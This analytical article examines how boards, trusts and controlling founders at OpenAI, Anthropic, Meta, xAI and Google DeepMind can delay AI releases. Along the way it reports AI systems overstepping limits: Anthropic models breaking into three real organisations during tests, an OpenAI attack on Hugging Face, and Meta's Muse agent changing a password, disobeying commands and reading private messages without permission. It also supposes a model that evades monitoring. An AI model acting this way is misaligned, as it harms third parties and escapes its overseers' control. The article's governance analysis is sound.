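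Under the California memorandum, OpenAI Group must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, without charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. So if the committee lacks staff, the Foundation has either not asked for them or not insisted. Perhaps its directors think the Group's 200 safety employees are enough. Most of those directors also sit on the Group's board, so they would be demanding staff from a company they help direct, and any staff the Group lent them would be checking their own employer.

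OpenAI has only partly addressed the complaint about overlapping boards. When Not For Private Gain published its report, Kolter was the only director who served solely on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI had filled its two newest seats, in July, with bank chief executives who serve on both boards. Christiano's appointment a few days later raised the number of nonprofit-only directors to two. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review written a year after the restructuring, accepts that this met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum. It may not have met the requirement on a strict reading of the word "current" in California's memorandum, though the review does not raise this point. Nine of the eleven directors still have duties to both organisations.

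The memorandum also requires the Group to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. None had appeared by early September, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain in the report when the committee had delayed models, what resources the committee had, and how it had learned of the year's incidents. The memorandum doesn't require those details, so OpenAI could comply with a general account of its progress.

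Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's special class of shares and the committee's contract will both survive the company's planned sale of shares to the public. OpenAI's finance chief has said the sale will come in 2027 or sooner. The special shares let the Foundation appoint the Group's directors, and it loses that right if it gives them up. The Foundation's board would make that choice, and would have to give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control. Public shareholders would have good reason to want the same confirmation, since a committee that is not allowed to consider their interests could hold back the company's main product.

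California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who negotiated the memorandum, sued OpenAI in November 2026. He called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and accused the company of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, ITPro reports. No court has tested these claims. If the state obtains internal documents through the case, they may show what the committee knew before July and which two models it delayed.

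## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees own no Anthropic shares and gain nothing from a quick launch, elects four of the company's seven directors. When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, its seven founders took a majority of the general votes and an effective veto over one of the trust's four seats. The trust now fills only three seats entirely by its own choice, one fewer than the four votes needed to win on a full board.

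There is little public evidence that the trust or the board has ever held back a model. Anthropic has restricted one of its most capable models and paused some of its training, but managers appear to have made those decisions. The directors' clearest role in limiting releases is approving the company's written safety policy, including a February 2026 revision that weakened its promise to pause.

### Why Anthropic wanted a trust

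Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and set up the company as a public benefit corporation (PBC) the next year. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company thought this legal form was not enough because a PBC's directors are not directly accountable to the public if they neglect the public's interests. Anthropic created the trust in 2023 so that somebody other than shareholders would elect directors.

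*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the company's outside lawyers, describes the original design. The trustees hold a special class of stock, Class T, which let them elect a number of directors that grew in stages. They were due to elect a majority of the board by 2027, according to an early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

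The trustees choose new trustees in consultation with the company, as Anthropic explained when it announced one of the appointments. They also advise the board and managers. They serve one-year terms but, as at the OpenAI Foundation, outsiders cannot vote them out.

The trust also has a right to advance notice of some decisions. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the company charter in force shortly before the listing required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain acts, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The notice was presumably meant to give the trust's directors a chance to try to stop them. Under an earlier charter, the trust got five days' notice before a transfer of stock with at least half the votes, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. A rule about transferring a model probably wouldn't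 cover an ordinary launch, because customers use the model without receiving a copy.

### Five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that the company filed on 26 October, describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust, which has one share | Elects and removes four directors, with a restriction on one of them; generally no other votes |
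| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven founders, which has one share | 50.1% of general votes, including elections for the other three directors |
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One vote per share, together 49.9% of general votes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote |

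Only Class A and Class N shares carry a financial interest in the company. Neither the trust's share nor the founders' Class F share pays anything, but the founders also own Class A stock. Financial Express lists their holdings, which total about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options. At the offering price of $83, those are worth roughly $141 billion, or about $20 billion per founder. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but they have far more money at stake in a launch than any trustee does.

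Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority decides. With all seven still there, four of them can outvote every other shareholder, and could also outvote Dario and Daniela Amodei. At Meta, by contrast, a single founder has the votes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that the seven have stayed together since they founded the company. That is reassuring about their commitment to the mission, but it also makes it less likely that four of them would vote against the chief executive.

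The founders' share of the vote will not shrink if they sell stock or the company issues more, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two charities have also irrevocably given Dario Amodei the right to vote their Anthropic stock. These extra votes don't affect the outcome of an ordinary election, which the founders win anyway, but they could help him in a vote that requires more than a simple majority.

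### Seven seats, one of them empty

The board had six members in early October 2026. The table shows who elected them, according to loops.

| Director | Background | Elected by |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive and founder | Common shareholders |
| Daniela Amodei | President, founder and chair of the board | Common shareholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Partner at the investment firm Spark Capital | Preferred shareholders |
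| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former White House official | The trust (inferred from the other seats) |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | The trust |
| Vacant | Held until May 2026 by Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent | The trust |

Razavi held a seat reserved for investors who had bought preferred stock while the company was private. Since the listing, the general vote has decided all three seats the trust does not elect, so she now needs the founders' support to keep hers.

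Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left directors elected by the trust with three of six seats, and the charter gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie. So the trust lacked a majority over the summer, when Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems and the company paused some of its training. The founders cannot be blamed for this, at least under the rules in force at the time, because the trustees were responsible for filling the seat.

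Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Both are outsiders whom the trust elected, so no manager sits on the committee, and Narasimhan comes from an industry that must show regulators a product is safe before selling it. But neither is an AI researcher, whereas OpenAI's safety committee has two. Anthropic also hasn't announced an agreement with a state like the one that protects the OpenAI committee's power to block a release.

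The committee may receive the outside auditor's reports under the White House accord in 2027, if Anthropic chooses it as the recipient. Its members would then rely less on what managers tell them.

Hastings is the lead independent director. The role matters more at Anthropic than at most companies because the chair, Daniela Amodei, is both the company's president and the chief executive's sister. She also sits on the nominating committee, which proposes candidates and can decide whether the trust gets its fourth director.

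### How a disagreement would play out

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that is better than any its competitors sell. Outside evaluators warn that the model may be able to evade monitoring, but managers consider the safeguards good enough. The founders want to launch, but the trustees want to wait three months.

The trustees can only elect directors, so they cannot order a delay. They could, however, replace any of their three directors who opposed one. The founders can do the same with the other three seats, because they would win by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every public investor voted for different candidates. If the trustees wanted to delay a model and the founders wanted to launch it, each group could therefore secure three votes.

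The seventh director has the deciding vote, so the board delays the model by four votes to three if she agrees with the trustees and launches it by the same margin if she agrees with the founders. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that the trust nominates this director, but needs the nominating committee's consent to appoint or remove her. The founders are expected to control that committee, so if she sided with them, the trustees would probably need the founders' consent to replace her.

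If the seat is empty, the vote is tied three to three. Under the charter that loops described, the chief executive would break the tie, provided he had no conflict of interest, and the model would launch. If that rule remained in force after the listing, the founders can gain by refusing to consent to anyone the trust nominates.

The trustees can be sure of only three directors, so the same arithmetic applies to dismissing the chief executive. An independent-minded seventh director is therefore much more valuable to the trust than a nominal fourth seat would suggest.

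The founders' veto can also protect a delay. If the founders wanted to hold a model back and the trustees thought this too cautious, the trustees could not install a seventh director to force the launch. The rule helps whichever side the current seventh director agrees with.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures, said the changes "watered down" the trust's authority but did not fundamentally change how the company is governed, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). His second point seems to understate the change, because the trust now needs the founders' consent to elect a majority of the board, which it didn't before. The trust still has more influence than any public shareholder.

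### Who can change or end the trust

Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The lawyers who described the design called this a failsafe that protected shareholders' interests. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that it might leave the trust with little real authority, since the company had not published the size of the supermajority. If a few large investors could reach it together, the trustees would have power only as long as those investors allowed it.

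loops found no such provision in the charter itself. The charter allowed the company to convert the trust's special share into ordinary stock only if the trust agreed, so the override had to be in the separate trust agreement, which was still secret. As late as 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. Four days later Anthropic published the trust and founder agreements as exhibits to its prospectus. The public had waited three years to see the rules for a body that was supposed to act in its interest.

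Fried and his co-author, Idan Reiter, saw the override as an advantage. Fortune (2026) reports that in their paper they prefer Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors can terminate the trust. OpenAI's investors have no similar way to remove the Foundation. Fried and Reiter think Anthropic's investors could stop trustees who went badly wrong before the trustees ruined the company.

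The founders' new share changes who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders can now do so if the employees join them. Outside investors are in a weaker position than Fried and Reiter assumed. If the supermajority is counted in general votes, investors cannot reach it without the founders, because everyone else combined has less than half the votes. The failsafe, which Anthropic's lawyers presented as protection for shareholders, would then mostly protect the founders.

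Giving employees a say makes some sense after the staff revolt at OpenAI in 2023. In a serious dispute, Anthropic's employees could use their Class E votes before staging a walkout. Rijo notes that employees who join a competitor lose this stock. This keeps the vote with people who still work at Anthropic.

It is hard to predict which side the employees would take. Many of them own valuable Class A stock and work for the founders, so they have reason to side against a trust that is slowing the company down. But The Irish Times reports that some have publicly called on Anthropic to train new models more slowly. The founders would at least have to persuade their staff before they could overrule the trust.

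The trust should gain power as founders leave. Once most of them have gone, the Class F share disappears and the trust becomes the most powerful voter. The board will then split into three groups serving three-year terms, so shareholders can replace only some directors in any year. This would slow down a hostile buyer, but also investors with good reason to be unhappy with the directors. Under Anthropic's plans, its directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public purpose if someone outside the trust got hold of the Class T share.

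### The trustees

Two of the five original trustees had strong backgrounds in AI risk. Paul Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studied how to make AI systems follow human intentions, and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Jason Matheny led the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises governments, and had worked on the risks of emerging technology. The other three, Neil "Buddy" Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, had mainly run charities.

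Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest with RAND's work on AI policy. Christiano left in April 2024 for a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In its first eight months, the trust had lost the trustees best able to question a technical safety claim.

Later appointees came from other fields. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined in 2025. Anthropic said his experience would help with the effects of powerful AI on global security. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined in January 2026. By the time of the listing, the trustees included Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Shah chairs the trust.

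Cuéllar has since moved from the trust to the company. His move weakens the claim that trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, though it does not mean that he was lenient with the company as a trustee. A trustee who hopes to work there has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, even if she owns no stock. Requiring former trustees to wait a year or two before joining would remove most of the problem.

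Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The careers of the trustees who joined after Christiano fit this view. In the prospectus, Anthropic says it intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but AI safety is much less well represented than the other three.

In the trust's defence, trustees mainly pick directors and don't review models. Bernanke has more experience than most alignment researchers of leading an institution under political and financial pressure, and the trustees could ask outside specialists for advice. But their lack of expertise matters more because the board lacks it too. Luke Muehlhauser, who funded AI safety research at the foundation Open Philanthropy, left the board in May 2024, when the trust appointed its first director, Kreps. The directors it has elected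 since then also come from business and government.

### A promise to pause, and its revision

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind, in September 2023. It sorted models into safety levels, each with its own requirements for security and preventing misuse. The company wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became more powerful faster than its safeguards improved. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic was then worth about $4 billion, and one longtime critic heard from employees more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", a reference to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them.

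Any change to the policy needed the board's approval, and the board had to consult the trust first. Management made the decisions about particular models. Under the 2024 version, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate. They had to share their decision and the evidence for it with the board and the trust before going ahead.

Anthropic's directors and trustees see the evidence while they can still object, which is better notice than OpenAI's directors got of ChatGPT in 2022. But managers do not need their approval, so a director who disagrees has to persuade a majority of the board to intervene. Jared Kaplan, who became the responsible scaling officer in 2024, is one of Anthropic's founders, so the people who judged whether a model was safe enough were among those with the most to gain from its success.

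In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third safety level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. It launched the model with stronger protections instead of delaying it. Shortly before, the company had narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered some attacks by insiders. This policy change needed the directors' approval. The main problem with a self-imposed policy is that the board can loosen a requirement just before it applies.

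Anthropic made the larger change on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote the policy around published safety plans and regular risk reports and dropped the unconditional promise to pause. Semafor reported that the company would no longer stop development for lack of safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Kaplan told Time that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training while others carried on.

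This is a serious argument, and much the same one supports the clause on competitors that OpenAI added to its framework in 2025. But the condition removes the promise when people would most want it, because a company in a close race is under the strongest pressure to cut corners and is also the least likely to have a significant lead. Managers would also judge the size of the lead themselves.

Under Anthropic's own rules, the revision needed the directors' approval, and they had to consult the trustees first. The directors may well have thought the old promise unrealistic and preferred one the company would keep. Neither the board's reasoning nor the trustees' advice is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether any director or trustee argued for keeping the old promise. The trust exists mainly to influence decisions like this one, but it did not prevent the change.

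### Mythos and the pauses of 2026

Anthropic's best-known act of restraint came less than two months later, in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to selected technology companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

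Restricting the model cost Anthropic revenue, because many customers would have paid for it. Anthropic also said that its scaling policy had not required the restriction. Managers can therefore be more cautious than the written rules require, at least when the danger is easy to demonstrate and a limited release still brings in customers and publicity. The announcement presented the restriction as the company's decision, and no director or trustee has publicly claimed to have asked for it. The policy may have led managers to share their evidence with the board, but that would not mean the board proposed the restriction.

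Anthropic's pauses in the summer followed an accident. On 30 July the company disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that staff had set up incorrectly. Some of the break-ins dated back to April. On 31 August Anthropic reported that it had stopped its external cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

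Anthropic paused only the riskiest part of its training, and, as at OpenAI, did so only after models had done damage during testing. Restricting a release could not have prevented that damage.

Nothing public shows whether the safety and risk committee learned of the break-ins before July, whether it asked for the pause, or whether the trustees discussed it. Anthropic's managers had plenty of reasons to act without being told to. They were preparing for a stock market listing, and OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had put every lab's testing under scrutiny. Kolter has described under oath the delays his committee requested at OpenAI, but nobody at Anthropic has given a similar account. Anthropic's directors may have been just as active, but believing so requires trusting the company.

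In September, Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let the evaluators in even if its competitors don't, but will slow its training only if they do too. He also notes that the company tells investors it could lose to its competitors unless it manages to use AI to build better AI. That plan would be hard to combine with a long pause.

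Amodei sounded much firmer on the day of the listing. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and said the company would not bend to business or political pressure. Taken literally, this promise is again unconditional, whereas the February policy includes a condition about a lead over competitors. If the two conflict, the policy is the better guide to what Anthropic will do, because staff use it when they decide about a model. Directors who wanted to hold Amodei to his statement could ask for that condition to be removed from the policy.

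### Whom the structure protects

Anthropic argues that the structure lets it put safety ahead of profit without investors punishing it. In the prospectus, the company describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader there, told The Irish Times that Anthropic would choose to act "in favour of safety rather than in favour of making money". Before the listing, he had taken many calls from investment managers, few of whom asked about governance.

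The structure clearly protects the board from shareholders' votes. Public investors cannot elect any director over the founders' opposition, and business partners who hold Class N shares generally have no vote. An investor who wanted Anthropic to launch faster could sell the stock, complain or, in rare cases, sue, but could not replace the board.

Investors and suppliers can still press the company through contracts. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Broadcom, which supplies chips, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes in place of rent. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if they are issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement. The Tech Portal puts the company's purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing power, at $895.4 billion. A long delay that reduced revenue could make these commitments harder to meet. The Harvard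 chapter on amoral drift described the same pressure from "superstakeholders" at OpenAI.

Anthropic can afford to delay a model for now. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and only $69.8 billion of its commitments were due within a year. The listing and a private share sale raised about $105 billion more. Anthropic could also keep selling its existing models during a three-month delay to one model. Needing money would be a poor excuse for rushing a launch in 2027, though it could become a better one if the company keeps signing contracts on this scale.

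The other objection is that the structure replaces pressure from investors with control by the founders. Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, said that "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves". He speaks for shareholders, who would like more votes, but the objection applies equally to safety because the seven founders run or help to run the company, control three board seats and can block a fourth.

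Founder control might still produce more caution than ordinary shareholders would. These founders gave up positions at OpenAI, restricted Mythos Preview and have asked for the industry to slow down. If they remain as careful as they say they are, their votes make it easier to delay a model over investors' objections. The trust was meant for cases where the founders are wrong or change as the company grows. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks it can hold Anthropic to account on safety only up to a point, according to Head Topics. The worked example suggests that the trust can make a launch difficult, but can stop it only with the help of one director whom the founders have accepted.

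The trustees can address the lack of expertise without changing any of these rules by electing an AI safety researcher to the seat that Kreps left. The board would then have at least one member able to judge the test results independently. If that seat is the one that needs the nominating committee's consent, the founders would have to agree to the choice.

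## Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind: boards under a controlling founder or parent

The founders of Meta, of xAI's owner SpaceX and of Google DeepMind's owner Alphabet have enough votes to replace directors who insist on a delay the founders oppose. Yet Meta held back an AI agent for several months in 2026, and Google at first gave its Gemini 4 Argon model only to vetted security specialists. Companies evidently delay or restrict models for reasons other than pressure from a strong board. It is harder to tell how long they will do so without such a board. Meta's delay reportedly ended when its founder decided to end it.

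### Meta: one shareholder and twelve directors

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chair. Most of his shares carry ten votes each, while those sold to the public carry one. He holds more than 61% of the votes and a 14% economic interest, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, the text of a shareholder proposal.

All of Meta's other directors joined after Zuckerberg became chief executive in 2004, so they are co-opted. They have another reason to defer to him, because he can vote out any director who tries to dismiss him.

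All five directors who joined Meta's board in 2025 counted as independent, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) Proxy Filing summary* (2025). They were Dana White, who runs the Ultimate Fighting Championship; John Elkann, who runs the Agnelli family's holding company; Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe; the investor Charlie Songhurst; and Dina Powell McCormick, a banker and former White House official. Collison and Songhurst had been in a group of four outsiders who began advising Meta's managers on technology and products in 2024. Nat Friedman, another member, now runs Meta's AI products. Meta (2026) told shareholders that Powell McCormick has since moved into management and co-leads the team responsible for its computing capacity. So some of these directors know a good deal about AI products, but they first worked on them as advisers to the managers they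 now oversee.

The privacy committee has the best-protected members of any committee on Meta's board. A 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission over the handling of users' data required the company, then called Facebook, to create it. The commission said members must be independent, an independent nominating committee would appoint them, and only a supermajority of the board could remove them. It wanted to end Zuckerberg's "unfettered control" over privacy decisions. He still elects the directors who would make up that supermajority. The settlement shows that a regulator can give directors at a controlled company some protection, but no regulator has demanded the same for AI safety.

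Shareholders put ten proposals to Meta's annual meeting on 27 May 2026. Two concerned AI, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc*. One was on oversight of AI data, and the other asked for a data protection assessment of the company's chatbots. Neither was about how Meta decides that a model is ready.

The vote totals for such proposals understate their support among Meta's other shareholders. Meta reported that 92.19% of the possible votes were represented at the meeting. Zuckerberg's 61% of all votes would therefore have been about 66% of those represented, so a proposal he opposed could have received at most about 34%. A result of 10% would mean that almost 30% of the other votes were in favour. The Illinois State Treasurer (2026) urged shareholders to back a proposal that Meta publish results separately for each class of share, which would let outsiders see this directly.

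### Why Meta delayed Muse, and why it stopped

Muse is an agent that operates apps and websites on a user's behalf. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) calls the delayed product a model, but Muse Spark, the model that later powered the agent, had been out since April.

*Inside Mark Zuckerberg's decision to pull the trigger on Meta's AI agent*, in The Indian Express, gives the fullest account of the delay. Friedman demonstrated Muse to Meta's directors in February 2026. By April the company had a version it could have released, according to Vishal Shah, its vice president of AI products, but it spent the following months on safety features. When employees tested the agent, it had sometimes disobeyed commands or led them to buy things from fraudulent websites.

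In August, Instinct, a start-up with 14 employees, suddenly succeeded with a similar agent. Three people with knowledge of the meeting told the newspaper that Zuckerberg then met Friedman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, and told them Muse was ready to release despite the risks. Wang and Friedman knew of recent problems in tests, including one in which Muse changed a user's password without permission. Meta released Muse on 8 September.

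A Meta spokesperson denied that pressure from Instinct was the reason and cited the months of delay as evidence of care. The three people are anonymous, so their account of Zuckerberg's motive deserves some caution. But the two accounts are compatible, since Meta could have delayed Muse out of concern for safety and then released it sooner because a competitor appeared.

The directors appear in this account only in February, months before the launch, when they watched a demonstration. A demonstration is a poor way to learn how a product fails. They may have received test results later, and the privacy committee had an obvious reason to ask for them. After the launch, Muse gave a user's address to a seller without permission and read another user's private messages. These are the kinds of harm the committee exists to prevent, though the newspaper reports only a few cases among more than 6.6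 million downloads. Zuckerberg alone decided to launch, and on that record his decision may have been reasonable.

A week after the launch, Zuckerberg cited the delay as evidence that labs do not need an industry-wide slowdown. He argued that each lab has its own reasons to be careful, because people will avoid agents that do not do what they ask and labs face heavy liability if their models cause harm. This plausibly explains why Meta waited without any director forcing it to, but it works best for harms that customers notice, such as a changed password. A model that helped someone attack a hospital might satisfy its user, and a court could take years to decide who was liable.

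### xAI: from benefit corporation to a division of SpaceX

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up this status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. The change may have had little effect on Grok, since benefit corporation laws leave directors wide discretion and Musk controlled the company. But it ended a legal duty to consider people outside the company, and the public learned of it more than a year later.

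xAI merged with Musk's social network X in March 2025. SpaceX then bought the combined company and filed to list its own shares, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

Musk has more control over SpaceX than Zuckerberg has over Meta. He holds 12.3% of the Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and 93.6% of the Class B shares, which carry ten. investingLive (2026) reports that this gives him 85.1% of the votes. SpaceX explains in its listing documents that the Class B holders elect a majority of the board and that both classes elect the rest together, so Musk decides every seat. Only the Class B holders can vote to remove him as chief executive, chair or director. Fortune (2026) quotes a letter in which overseers of investment funds complained that "as a mathematical matter" he could be fired only if he voted against himself. At Anthropic, by comparison, four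 of the seven founders must agree before the group can use its majority.

Musk chairs SpaceX's nine-member board, according to RTÉ's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*. IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO* names finance chief Bret Johnsen, Google executive Donald Harrison and five investors as directors. One of the investors, Ira Ehrenpreis, is also a director of Tesla, Musk's car company. The board oversees rockets, satellites and a social network as well as xAI.

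SpaceX is a controlled company, so the usual independence rules do not limit Musk's choice of directors. xAI promised an independent board committee to oversee its safety controls when it signed the White House accord, but Musk could vote out every committee member.

On 8 July 2025, after xAI had told Grok to be less wary of politically incorrect claims, the chatbot praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI deleted posts and later apologised, but on 9 July it launched a new model, Grok 4, without publishing a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called this irresponsible, and xAI released a short report in August. OpenAI and Google had also published reports late or launched after hurried tests, so the criticism from competitors was partly hypocritical. But xAI had more warning than they did, because its existing product had failed in public the day before the launch.

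The second decision concerned Grok's image tool. Around the start of 2026, X users used it to generate large numbers of sexualised pictures of real women, and some of children. xAI first limited the feature to paying subscribers. It blocked edits that showed real people in revealing clothing only after British and Californian authorities had opened investigations and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok. This was release restraint, since xAI limited a product for safety reasons, but xAI acted after the harm had occurred and under the threat of penalties.

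Both episodes happened before SpaceX bought xAI, so they are evidence about a private company under Musk's control, not about SpaceX's current directors. They do show that a founder-controlled company can be much less cautious before a launch than Meta was with Muse.

### DeepMind's attempt to escape its parent

When Google bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014, the founders got it to promise an ethics board. Google never announced the board's members. The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. In May 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that they had wanted the kind of legal structure nonprofits use, because they thought a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google had ended the talks, and DeepMind's managers had told staff in April. Instead, a review board made up mostly of Google executives would oversee the ethics of the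 lab's work.

DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power with Google, which owned all the shares and had covered the lab's losses for years. They also lacked the legal power that OpenAI's directors had in 2023, so Google alone could decide whether to grant them independence.

DeepMind's founders may have gained a different kind of influence by staying at Google. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain, and put Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, in charge of the combined group. An independent DeepMind would have had no authority over the models Google built itself. But Hassabis now has to run a product line for a company in a close race, which is roughly the situation the founders had hoped to avoid.

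Google also announced an outside body, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, on 26 March 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times that year to discuss questions such as facial recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Critics also objected to the inclusion of the head of a drone company. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined to serve. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

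The dispute was about who sat on the council, but its limited powers were a bigger weakness. It could only advise, so it could not have stopped a launch whoever its members were. With four meetings a year, it would also have depended on what Google chose to show it. The episode shows how hard it is for a company to choose outsiders whom both its staff and the public will accept as judges.

### Alphabet's board

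Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold 27.4% and 25.3% of Alphabet's votes, or 52.7% together, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. Neither can decide an election alone, so other shareholders would decide if the founders disagreed about a director, which could not happen at Meta or SpaceX.

Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists ten directors, seven of them independent, including the chair, former Stanford University president John Hennessy. Only three directors joined in or after 2019, the year Sundar Pichai became chief executive in December, so co-option (the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office) is at most 0.3, far lower than at OpenAI. This measure of loyalty to the chief executive is misleading at Alphabet because the founders, Larry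 Page and Sergey Brin, decide who keeps a seat. The low figure suggests that the board could dismiss Pichai over a reckless launch if Page and Brin agreed, but it is not evidence that the board could resist the founders.

In October 2025 Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee, the closest it has to an AI safety committee. It oversees legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. Hennessy linked it to the board's work on emerging technology and generative AI, but the summary of its duties does not mention model safety. Its three members, Roger Ferguson, Martin Chávez and Robin Washington, also make up the Audit Committee. The new committee met once in 2025, while the Audit Committee met 13 times.

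The Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE), a Canadian group for responsible investors, wanted the oversight of AI to be more explicit. In a letter for the 2026 meeting, SHARE (2026) urged shareholders to have it written into the Audit Committee's charter. The proposal, as given in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, covers the responsible development and deployment of AI and its effects on human rights. The board opposed it, saying that the directors already had technical depth and that the new committee was already in place.

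The table gives the results for this proposal, the three others on AI, and one for equal voting rights. Alphabet does not publish votes by class, so the last column is an estimate from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*. It assumes that every ten-vote share was voted as the board recommended. Insiders hold nearly all of these shares.

| Proposal, June 2026 | Votes for (millions) | Support | Estimated support without the ten-vote shares |
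|---|---|---|---|
| Report on water use and AI | 185 | 1.50% | 4.6% |
| AI oversight in the Audit Committee's charter | 461 | 3.73% | 11.5% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 1,146 | 9.26% | 28.6% |
| Report on oversight of data used for AI | 1,511 | 12.21% | 37.6% |
| One vote per share | 3,847 | 31.10% | 95.9% |

The founders' votes defeated the proposal for equal voting, which almost all outside shareholders seem to have wanted. The AI proposals would have failed even without the founders' votes. The one closest to board oversight of model safety got little more than a tenth of the outside vote. Some investors may have opposed it because they accepted the board's argument about the new committee or disliked the choice of the Audit Committee. But the result is evidence that outside shareholders would not make boards stricter about AI even if founders let them.

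### Who approves a Gemini release

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does not identify who makes the final decision to release a model. Staff test a new model against two kinds of threshold. A "critical capability level" marks an ability that could contribute to severe harm, such as substantial help with a major cyberattack. A "tracked capability level", which Google added in April 2026, marks a lower level of danger. If a model reaches either, staff add safeguards and assess the remaining risk. Google may release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" finds that risk acceptable. For the critical levels, staff must also supply a safety case.

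The phrase could refer to a committee of executives, a single manager or a group of directors. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a team member at the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the new lower thresholds but criticises the governance section. That section leaves open who can block a release and what happens when internal teams disagree. This matters more to an outsider than most of the technical detail, because a strict threshold is of little use if the person who wants the launch also decides whether the risk is acceptable.

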